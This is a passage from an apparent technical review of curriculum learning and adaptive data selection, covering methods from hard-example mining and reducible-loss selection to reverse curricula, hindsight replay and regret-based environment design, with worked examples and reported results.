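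On 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories, prediction gain sped up learning and let the network complete more tasks, but most other measures matched uniform sampling or did worse. Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suggest that even under uniform sampling, the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its gradients, which is another form of implicit curriculum.

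Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, reward the absolute slope of the learning curve, so a task also gets more practice when the model is forgetting it. Suppose accuracy on four tasks changes as follows:

| Task | Before | After | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

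The teacher favours B and then C. It can't distinguish A, which the model has mastered, from D, which the model can't learn yet. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) makes the related objection that when the model isn't improving on any task, the teacher samples them all equally, and much of the training goes to tasks the model can't start learning yet.

When Matiisen and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to nine digits, their teacher algorithms beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. Each of these results came from only three runs. Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent to cross mazes in the video game Minecraft, an early case of choosing environments automatically. The agent learned about as well with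 the teacher algorithm as with a hand-made curriculum, and much more slowly with uniform sampling.

### Adaptive training of language models

Language-model pretraining now uses bandits and measures of learning progress mostly to choose among sources of text. *Mixtera* (2025), a system for managing training data, implements Adaptive Data Optimization, which changes the mixture according to the model's progress on each domain. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes similar methods that treat each domain as an arm of a bandit, and finds that the design of the reward still limits them. Each domain contains both easy and hard text, so these methods adapt to the learner without ordering examples by difficulty.

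Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, count the compute used to choose data as well as to train. Their method, OP-MIX, first trains normally for 20% of the budget. It then trains a small add-on to the current model for each domain, blends the add-ons to predict the effect of different mixtures, and continues training with the mixture predicted to work best. In tests on five domains with models of 150 to 530 million parameters, OP-MIX improved average perplexity by 6.3% over training without mixing (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). It matched a similar method that trains a full copy of the model for each domain, while using up to 14% less total compute.

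No competing method did better with less compute. This is a weaker result than outperforming ordinary training at equal compute, because ordinary training uses no compute to select examples and could have used that compute for extra updates.

Curricula by difficulty are more common in instruction tuning, where datasets are small enough to score. In *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) present CAMPUS, a method that sorts the same data in four ways: by length, variety of vocabulary, current loss and a learned difficulty score. The square-root formula of Platanios and colleagues sets how fast training advances through each ranking. At every step, CAMPUS compares the next batch from each ranking and trains the model on the one with the lowest perplexity. (The paper's pseudo-code picks the highest, but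 the text clearly describes the lowest.) In tests of maths, coding and conversation with a LLaMA model, CAMPUS scored 7.0% higher on average than two curricula that each used a single fixed difficulty score.

All the methods used the same training data, but CAMPUS needs extra computation to measure perplexity, train the scoring model and re-sort the remaining data as the model changes. The backward pass of an update takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass, so scoring a batch, which needs only a forward pass, takes about a third as much compute as an update. Re-scoring 300 remaining batches would take about as much compute as 100 updates. Even a method that scored one extra batch per step would have to reach the same result in 25% fewer updates to use no more compute than training without scoring.

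*Teaching by Failure* (2025) uses self-paced learning as a baseline and tries to improve on it, arguing that loss is a noisy measure of difficulty. Its method generates new problems, checks the model's answers with a program, and bases the next round of training on the ones it got wrong. Choosing problems adaptively is now also common in reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the model's attempts at a problem determine its difficulty score.

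### Separating order from selection

An adaptive experiment can show that a whole training system reaches a given score sooner than uniform sampling, and that it uses less compute, provided the total includes the compute used for scoring. It can't show by itself that the order of the examples was responsible, because the method also changes how much the model trains on each task and which examples it leaves out. The method's choices also depend on the model's starting weights, so two runs may train on different data.

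An experimenter could separate the effects of selecting examples, ordering them and adapting to the learner by recording every batch that an adaptive run uses, then training two new networks on those batches. The first would see the batches in shuffled order, which keeps the selection but removes the order. The second would start from different weights and see the batches in their original order, which keeps both but stops the schedule from responding to the learner. If the first network did as well as the original, the gain came from selection. If only the second did, the order mattered but a fixed schedule would have been enough, and later runs could reuse it without repeating the scoring.

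## Experiments that favour hard examples

Self-paced learning begins with examples that the current model already fits. Many other methods do the opposite and concentrate on what the model gets wrong. Researchers often group these methods together, but they include three different practices. With ten examples ranked from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), they look like this:

| Practice | Early in training | Late in training | What changes |
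|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-first (anti-curriculum) | 9 and 10 | all ten | the order |
| Hard-weighted | all ten, with 10 counting most | all ten, with 10 counting most | the emphasis |
| Hard-only | 8, 9 and 10 | 8, 9 and 10 | the dataset |

Showing hard examples first made no visible difference in Wu and colleagues' long training runs on images. Most of the evidence in favour of hard examples comes from experiments that give them more weight or train only on them, and those experiments don't test order.

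### Object detection and its surplus of easy examples

Hard-example mining developed in object detection, where a model must find and name the objects in an image. A detector examines many regions of each image, and nearly all are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) puts the imbalance at up to 100,000 background regions per object in detectors that slide a window across the image. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio dealt with this imbalance by training a face detector on a small random set of backgrounds, then repeatedly adding backgrounds that it wrongly detected as faces.

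Their method has to freeze the model during each search, which would make deep networks very slow to train. Online hard example mining searches within each update instead. An update uses two images, with about 2,000 candidate regions in each:

1. The network computes features for the whole image once.
2. A smaller network uses these features to compute the loss of every region.
3. The program sorts the regions by loss and drops any that overlap heavily with a higher-loss region.
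4. It updates the model on the 64 remaining regions with the highest loss in each image.

The regions share the features from step 1, so scoring all of them adds little work. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes no more computation than it would for 64 random regions. Mining raised the mean average precision of a mid-sized detector by 2.4 points (on a 100-point scale) over sampling rules that already roughly approximated it. It also removed the need to set the ratio of objects to background by hand, because the loss on a class that is sampled too rarely rises until its regions are selected.

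Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every region and changed the loss instead. If q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the focal loss is

−(1 − q)^γ log q

Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and γ = 2 worked best in their experiments. This table compares an easy background region with an object that the model has nearly missed, using γ = 2:

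| | Easy background (q = 0.9) | Missed object (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| Factor (1 − q)² | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Focal loss | 0.00105 | 1.87 |

If there are 1,000 such backgrounds for each missed object, the backgrounds make up 98% of the total ordinary loss but only 36% of the total focal loss. Training with the focal loss still computes every gradient, but it saves computation by making an accurate one-stage detector possible, without a separate stage to propose likely regions. Lin and colleagues' best detector trained with this loss was more accurate than any earlier one-stage or two-stage detector on COCO, a standard benchmark.

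### Choosing updates by gradient or loss

Importance sampling also favours hard examples, but corrects for this. It draws example i with probability πᵢ and divides its gradient by Nπᵢ, where N is the number of examples, so the average update is the same as under uniform sampling. Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and 9, with an average of 5. Uniform sampling produces either 1 or 9. If the program draws them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the corrected gradients are 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 and 9/(2 × 0.9) = 5, so every draw gives the exact average. Real gradients point in different directions, so some noise remains, but sampling in proportion to gradient size minimises it, and the model therefore needs fewer updates.

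Computing an example's gradient takes about as much work as training on it, so Katharopoulos and Fleuret used the loss as a substitute that is quick to compute in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017). In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), they replaced the loss with an upper bound on the gradient's size that is also quick to compute.

Selective-Backprop, which Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, makes no such correction. It computes each example's loss, finds where that loss ranks among recent losses, and keeps the example with probability

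(percentile)^β

With β = 2, an example at the 50th percentile has a 25% chance of selection and one at the 90th has an 81% chance. On average, the method keeps a third of the examples. If scoring an example takes one unit of compute, ordinary training takes about three units per example. Selective-Backprop uses one unit to score each example and three to train on each one it keeps, an average of two units per example. Reusing old scores in two of every three epochs lowers this to about 1.3.

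Selective-Backprop came within 10% of ordinary training's final error 3.4 times faster than ordinary training did on a large set of house-number photographs, and 1.4 times faster on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training reached lower errors when the time budget was very large.

Later comparisons cast doubt on these speedups. In *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) added training on a random subset of each batch, a control that earlier work had left out. Choosing high-loss examples did not consistently beat choosing at random. Some of the speedup may therefore come from doing fewer backward passes, regardless of which examples the method skips.

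Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found in *No Train No Gain* that several papers, including the one on Selective-Backprop, had compared a faster method with ordinary training before the learning rate had finished falling. Models usually reach their best performance only at the end of that decay. Kaddour and colleagues pretrained a language model with 120 million parameters for 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card, timing the learning rate to finish falling at the end of each run. After 24 hours, the average score on a set of language tasks was 78.3 for ordinary training and 77.9 for Selective-Backprop. Ordinary training still matched Selective-Backprop when they excluded the time spent selecting examples.

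### When the hardest examples have wrong labels

A mislabelled example keeps a high loss until the model memorises it, so hard-example mining selects it repeatedly. The focal loss also emphasises mislabelled examples. If the model gives a probability of 90% to the label of each of 1,000 easy examples and 1% to the label of one mislabelled example, the mislabelled example makes up 4% of the total ordinary loss and 81% of the total focal loss. Lin and colleagues describe the focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of large errors, as self-paced learning does with its cap. This emphasis may do little harm in detection if most high-loss regions have correct labels.

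Selective-Backprop still worked when Jiang, Wong and colleagues scrambled 1% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, but when they scrambled 20%, its final error was higher than with ordinary training.

Importance sampling should be safer, because its correction gives a mislabelled example the same average influence as in ordinary training. The method still wastes draws on mislabelled examples, though. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Choosing examples by gradient size gave 23% accuracy without the correction and 84% with it, compared with 85% for uniform sampling.

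### Hard for the current model, easy for the best one

Researchers have reported gains from both easy-first curricula and hard-example mining. Weinshall and Amir resolve this contradiction by distinguishing an example's global difficulty, which is its loss under the best model, from its local difficulty, which is its loss under the current model. If they are right, a good score for choosing training examples should rise with local difficulty and fall with global difficulty.

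The score that Mindermann and colleagues use, the reducible holdout loss, has this form:

reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under a reference model

The reference model trains only on held-out data, so it has never seen the example. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to find the example that would most reduce the loss on the held-out data if the model trained on it. Testing every candidate would be far too slow. Bayes' rule lets them reverse the question and ask how much the held-out data helps a model predict the example, which takes only two losses to estimate. Here are three examples with made-up losses:

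| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a shirt, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A photograph of a shirt with the label "dress" | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| A shirt from an unfamiliar angle, not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Hard-example mining would choose the mislabelled shirt, and self-paced learning would choose the photograph the model already labels correctly. Reducible loss selects the third photograph, because its label is predictable from other data and the current model hasn't learned it yet.

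At each step, Mindermann and colleagues scored ten times as many examples as they needed and trained on the top tenth. They also tested each half of the formula separately, which makes their results a direct test of the proposed resolution. Final accuracy was:

| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Highest current loss | Lowest reference loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
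| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |

Clothing-1M contains about a million images from the web, many with wrong labels. Choosing examples by reference loss alone works like a curriculum that never moves on from the easy examples, and it did badly on every dataset. Choosing by current loss alone worked only on the clean CIFAR-10 images. Choosing by the difference between the two losses did best on every dataset.

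On the CIFAR datasets, the reference model learned from images that the uniform runs never used, which could have favoured reducible loss. But Mindermann and colleagues found similar speedups without extra data, by training two reference models on half of the images each and having each score the other half. On Clothing-1M, where the uniform runs used all the data, selection reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps on average across several networks. It reduced computation by much less, a factor of 2.7 for the network where they measured it.

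Reducible loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual example, because the reference model does badly on both. Mindermann and colleagues treat unusual examples as less worth learning, since few test examples resemble them, but warn that this could hurt performance on minority groups.

The method did worse than ordinary training in the language-model runs of Kaddour and colleagues, scoring 75.7 against 77.1 after six hours and 77.8 against 78.3 after 24. The image experiments support the resolution as an account of which examples are useful, but the language-model runs show that finding those examples may not be worth the time.

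### How the best difficulty depends on the amount of data

Permanently removing easy examples is called pruning. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed pruning in a model where a linear "teacher" labels random inputs and a "student" learns from a selected subset. An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the two labels. All the labels are correct, so no hard example is misleading.

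Sorscher and colleagues found that it is best to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies. Hard ones fix its exact position, but a model with little data overfits to them. They saw the same switch from easy to hard when they trained an image network on different amounts of CIFAR-10. A similar reversal appeared in Khan and colleagues' model of teaching, where examples at the boundary were best only once irrelevant features had been ruled out.

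In this model, the error of a student trained on random examples is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the error takes twice as much data. With ideal pruning, the error falls at least exponentially. The share of examples kept must shrink as the original dataset grows, because with a fixed share the error eventually goes back to falling at the slower rate.

Favouring hard examples also requires an accurate difficulty score. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a briefly trained "probe" model. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they could discard about 20% of the images with little loss of accuracy using the best scores, but most scores that had worked on small datasets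 did poorly. Discarding images by any of the scores also made the classes less balanced, so they had to restore some of the balance separately.

The distinction between the current model and the best model doesn't explain this switch, because the best model is the same however much data the student has. An example can be learnable in principle and still be a poor choice for a student with too few other examples to learn from it.

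### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence for favouring high-loss text in pretraining is limited. Rasal (2026), in *Predictive Batch Scheduling*, trained a model with 130 million parameters on about 160 million tokens (word pieces), drawing text with high predicted loss twice as often as text with medium predicted loss. Its final validation loss was 0.0050, compared with 0.0053 for uniform sampling. But a loss of 0.005 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 99.5%, which isn't plausible for a model this small on ordinary unseen text. The validation text may have been highly repetitive or may have overlapped with the training data, so the comparison is weak evidence. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that also gives high-loss samples more weight, and says it speeds up convergence.

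*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) took the opposite approach in a run on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. It weighted each domain by one over the square root of its loss, so a domain with a quarter of the loss got twice the weight. This worked about as well as a fixed 1:2 weighting and avoided the trial runs needed to find that ratio. A high loss on a whole domain may only mean that its text is unpredictable.

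In supervised fine-tuning, the best difficulty again depends on the amount of data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using the length of the worked solution to measure difficulty. For each number of examples, an intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose as the number of examples grew. Removing the longest tenth of solutions helped when the dataset was small and hurt when it was large. Their comparisons fixed the number of examples, so the harder sets contained more text, which may explain part of the pattern.

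Liu and colleagues used synthetic arithmetic problems to look for the cause. Training on easy problems improved performance on easy tests but worsened it on hard ones. Training on a small set of very hard problems worsened performance at every level. A stronger starting model did best when trained on harder problems, which supports measuring difficulty relative to the current model.

The success of hard-only training also depends on whether hard examples teach the easier skills. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles kept improving performance on easier ones. The effect was much weaker for arithmetic word problems and coding, where the model needed continued practice on easier problems.

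Hard examples helped in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), which tested whether a translation system uses the required technical terms. With the same amount of fine-tuning data, accuracy on those terms rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. A mixture in which a quarter of the examples were hard achieved 71% of this gain. A random sample came close to the hard-only result because the source text contained many hard sentences. In reinforcement learning, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports the largest gains from GRPO training on the hardest tenth of problems.

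The broadest recent comparison favours choosing examples at random over choosing them by difficulty. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They kept between 1% and 75% of the data, choosing the hardest examples by five scores. Random selection was always competitive and often best. All the scores except perplexity required training on the full dataset first, which cancels much of the computation saved by using less data.

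Pandia and colleagues think that the hardest examples resemble one another too much. They grouped the training examples into clusters and compared each selected subset's distribution across the clusters with the full dataset's. Subsets that matched the full dataset more closely tended to produce higher accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in magnitude. They then chose one random example from each of many clusters. On the question sets, this did about as well as random selection, and choosing the hardest example in each cluster did no better.

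They also tested a varied collection of 50,000 instructions. After fine-tuning on 500 of them, a model given the highest-perplexity examples solved 6.5% of a set of programming problems, while one given random examples solved 30.8%. With 12,500 examples, the figures were 31.4% and 37.5%, and a model given examples from every cluster solved 40.2%. These experiments don't test the resolution that Weinshall and Amir proposed, because none of the five scores compares the current model's loss with a better model's. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer by estimating how much each example would reduce the loss on held-out data. It does this by placing examples in the model's prompt, which avoids training a separate reference model.

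## Reinforcement learning experiments with rare rewards

Most of the experiments so far gave the model the correct answer for each example. A reinforcement learning agent learns only from rewards, so when these are rare, whether it learns the task at all can depend on the curriculum.

Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and only the last one brings a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). After 10,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of having received any reward. Until it does, every attempt scores zero, so the agent has no signal to learn from.

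The odds improve steeply as the agent gets better at each choice:

| Chance of getting each choice right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

A curriculum therefore only has to get the agent partway. Once the agent succeeds now and then, ordinary training can do the rest.

### Starting near the goal

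Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots backwards from a finished task. In one task, a robot arm with seven joints had to insert a key into a lock, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it further in and turn it back. The only reward came when the key reached its final position. Their method works like this:

1. Begin with one state in which the task is complete.
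2. Put the robot in that state and let it move at random for 50 steps, recording the states it passes through.
3. Train the robot to reach the goal from a sample of those states.
4. Keep the starting states from which it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.
5. Let the robot move at random from those states to find new ones, and return to step 3.

The random movements keep the new starting states realistic, because the arm can physically occupy any state it reaches by moving. Changing the joint angles directly might put the arm inside the lock.

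In the 20-choice task, the agent would start one choice from the goal. Suppose ten successes teach it one choice. It succeeds half the time, so it learns the last choice in about 20 attempts. It then starts two choices from the goal and again succeeds about half the time, because it already knows the last choice. After 20 stages, or 400 attempts, it can do the whole task. A task with 40 choices would take about 800 attempts, while random exploration would need about a trillion to find the reward once.

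The order of starting positions accounts for only part of this reduction. An agent that began each attempt at a random one of the 20 positions would also learn the last choice first, then the one before it. Only one attempt in 20 would start at the most useful distance, so the agent would need up to 8,000 attempts. Access to easy starting positions reduces the number of attempts from over a million to at most 8,000, and ordering them reduces it to 400.

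The agent also has to learn each choice reliably. If it gets each learned choice right only 90% of the time, its success rate from 17 choices away is 9%. With the 10% cut-off, the starting point would then not move further back until the agent improved.

On the robot tasks, starting from random positions worked much worse than this calculation suggests. With uniform sampling, the arm succeeded about 2% of the time on the key task and 10% on the task of fitting a ring over a peg. It succeeded only when the key was almost in place or the ring was already on the peg. About one in seven of the test positions had the ring on the peg, so uniform sampling included easy starts, but the arm didn't learn from them how to succeed from farther away. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions.

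Florensa and colleagues also tried expanding from all previous starts, whatever their success rate. This still beat uniform sampling but learned more slowly than the full method, so both expanding backward and selecting starts by success rate helped. Rewarding the arm for getting closer to the goal was not a substitute for their method. Adding this reward to the method made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened results on the key task.

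### One demonstration, played from its end

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and a rope and jump over a skull before earning any points. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. For *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen recorded one good game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They started the agent near the end of this recording and moved the start further back whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recorded score from that point on.

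The agent trained on the game's score and didn't have to copy the recorded moves. Starting from the beginning of the game, it eventually scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration and 41,098 for the best earlier method. It also used a key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known would reappear. They found that moving the starting point in response to the agent's success was crucial on this game, and that a schedule fixed in advance didn't achieve good results.

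They also tested the method on a toy problem like the 20-choice task, where a wrong choice at any point sends the agent off a cliff. With the demonstration, the number of steps needed to learn grew with the square of the number of choices, rather than exponentially as it did without the demonstration.

The Montezuma's Revenge result comes from a single two-week training run on 128 graphics processors. The agent had learned something close to a fixed route. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to about 10,000. On two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, Salimans and Chen couldn't find settings that worked for the whole curriculum.

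### Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty

A curriculum can also keep the starting state fixed and move the goal. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, describes this as forward expansion, the opposite of working backwards from a goal. This approach suits an agent that has to reach many places, such as every point in a maze.

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) used the same range of success rates, 10% to 90%, to define goals of intermediate difficulty. Unlike learnability, which peaks at 50%, this rule treats all goals in the range alike. One network learns to classify whether a goal is in the range, and another is trained to generate goals that the first classifies as in range. As the agent improves, harder goals fall within the range, and the generator shifts to producing them.

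In a maze with several branching paths, the agent could reach 1.4% of the possible goals after one round of training, 53% after ten rounds and 98% after a hundred. In a related task with a four-legged robot, the generator was far from precise, with only about 20% of the goals in use at any time being of intermediate difficulty. But the robot learned almost as fast as when a search that used far more resources picked only suitable goals. Uniform sampling did very poorly because most goals were impossible or still out of reach. When a reward for closeness to the goal replaced the simple success signal, the robot learned to stand still.

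Asymmetric self-play uses a second agent to set the goals. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes the standard form. One agent, Alice, acts for a while, and the state she ends in becomes the goal for the other agent, Bob, who starts where she started. Bob earns a reward for reaching the goal, and Alice earns one when he fails. Every goal is possible because Alice has just reached it, and Bob can learn from her actions if he fails.

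In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), OpenAI researchers used this method to train a simulated robot arm to move blocks. Alice learned to build towers and to keep one balanced with a joint of the arm, and Bob eventually learned to do the same by using Alice's actions as demonstrations. But when Florensa and colleagues adapted the method to a maze, Alice often settled on a narrow set of suggestions that taught Bob little. Alice also needs about as many practice attempts as Bob, which doubles the total.

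### Turning failures into successes at other goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from failed attempts without choosing easier goals in advance. For example, suppose a hockey player's shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further right, so it still teaches the player how to hit that spot.

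"Hindsight Experience Replay" includes a toy problem in which an agent sees a string of bits, flips one bit at a time and earns a reward only when the string matches a target. Suppose the string starts as 00000, the target is 11010, and the agent ends at 01100. With ordinary training, the agent learns almost nothing from this attempt. Hindsight replay stores the attempt twice, once with the original target and once with 01100 as the target. The second copy counts as a success, so the agent learns how to reach 01100. The network takes the target as an input, so what it learns about one target can help with others.

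The agent solved this problem for strings of up to 13 bits (about 8,000 possible states) without hindsight replay, and for strings of 50 bits (about a quadrillion states) with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and move it. The standard algorithm learned none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped only slightly, and only on the sliding task. With hindsight replay, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. The team then moved the lifting policy to a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in the measured position of the box.

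"Hindsight Experience Replay" describes its method as an implicit curriculum. At first the substitute goals are ones that an untrained agent can reach by accident, and they get harder as the agent improves. Nobody has to rank the goals or control where the agent starts. Learning to pick up a box did require some help, so half the attempts began with the box already in the gripper. This later turned out to be unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table instead of in the air.

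Hindsight replay still relies on the agent eventually getting near the real goals. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of this falls exponentially with distance, so an agent with distant goals may only ever learn from its failures. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the hindsight idea to robots that follow instructions in words. When a robot fails at a task, the method identifies which task the attempt did accomplish and trains on that, so that progress can transfer to the original task.

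### Varying the environment

Other experiments change the whole environment. Robots that learn in simulation often fail in the real world because no simulator is exact. Domain randomization addresses this by varying properties such as friction and mass during training, so that the real world resembles one more variation. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this by generating a wider and harder range of conditions as training progressed. A robot hand trained only in simulation could then manipulate a real Rubik's cube to solve it. They credit both the automatic randomization and a custom-built robot, so the result doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

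Video games with automatically generated levels make it easier to measure such effects, because researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored each level by the average gap between the reward the agent predicted and the reward it got. The gap is small on levels the agent has mastered and on levels where it always fails, because it predicts both outcomes correctly. The gap is largest on levels the agent is starting to solve.

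With its best settings on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Prioritized Level Replay replays the highest-scoring level about 90% of the time. Otherwise it favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date. The method improved results only when it used both rules.

The agents trained on 200 levels of each game. On new levels, they scored 28% higher on average with level replay than with uniform sampling, and significantly higher on 10 of the 16 games. Combining level replay with a method that alters the images during training raised the gain to 76%, while altering the images alone gave 30%. A version of Matiisen and colleagues' teacher, which rewards changes in the agent's score, gained only 3%. In a separate maze game, level replay with 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling from about four billion. It moved gradually to harder levels, although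 it had no information about their difficulty.

### Designing environments to maximise regret

Level replay can only choose among levels that a generator has already produced, and random generators rarely produce anything as structured as a maze. A second agent, the adversary, could design the levels instead, but if it earns a reward whenever the learner fails, it can wall off the goal and make the level impossible.

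Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by rewarding the adversary for regret, which is the gap between the best possible result on a level and the learner's result:

regret = best achievable reward − learner's reward

Nobody knows the best achievable reward on a new level, so their method, PAIRED, trains another agent, the antagonist, on the same levels. It uses the difference between the antagonist's reward and the learner's as an estimate. Here are four mazes with made-up rewards, where a faster solution earns more:

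| Maze | Learner | Antagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Long winding path | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only when the learner fails would rate the last two mazes equally. Regret is highest for the short detour, the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve reliably. As the learner improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes to get any reward, which produces a curriculum. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

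They then tested the agents on mazes designed by people, which the agents had never seen. The agents solved two of the hardest at these rates:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary rewarded for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, but agents trained on random levels never solved either maze.

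PAIRED also has a theoretical guarantee. If training reaches a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the learner's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. In practice, training may never reach that point, and the adversary also has to learn from rare rewards. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extended the guarantee to a modified form of level replay, in which the agent practises only on levels it has already tried and that scored highly.

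The next step was to edit good levels instead of waiting for a random generator to produce them. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents ACCEL, which starts with empty rooms, makes small random changes such as adding a block or moving the goal, and keeps the new level if its estimated regret is high. This assumes that a small change to a useful level usually gives another useful one. After the same number of updates, agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of a set of unseen mazes, while those trained with level replay solved less than 80%. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes later changes to PAIRED that made it perform about as well as these methods.

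### Whether the estimates track regret

Level replay and ACCEL estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues compared these estimates with learnability on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. One common estimate had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Another had a weak correlation, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had mastered. The agents were therefore spending much of their training on levels they could already solve. The estimates are probably inaccurate because the robot sees only part of its surroundings and so predicts reward poorly.

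An alternative method measures learnability directly. It runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training levels from these and half at random. After 50 updates, it repeats the search.

To test robustness, each agent was run on 10,000 random solvable levels of the navigation task, then retested on the levels where it did worst, since an agent can do badly on a level by chance. Averaged over all the levels, the methods performed about equally. On the worst levels, the agents trained by learnability did clearly better, and they also did better on the worst levels of two maze benchmarks. On hand-designed mazes in one of those benchmarks, most methods were again about equal. The comparisons mostly held computing time equal, which matters because measuring success rates takes extra attempts.

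The problem seems to be the estimates of regret, not regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues scored solvable levels by their true failure rate, which is close to true regret, the score worked as well as learnability. But this required knowing which levels were solvable. Without that knowledge, the same score favoured impossible levels and did badly. Learnability avoids this because it's zero on impossible levels.

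Researchers have responded by adopting learnability and by improving the estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret but adds the agent's error in predicting what will happen next and a measure of how much practice on one level helps with others. In its tests, adding the prediction error made levels get harder sooner, and adding the measure of transfer between levels improved results further.

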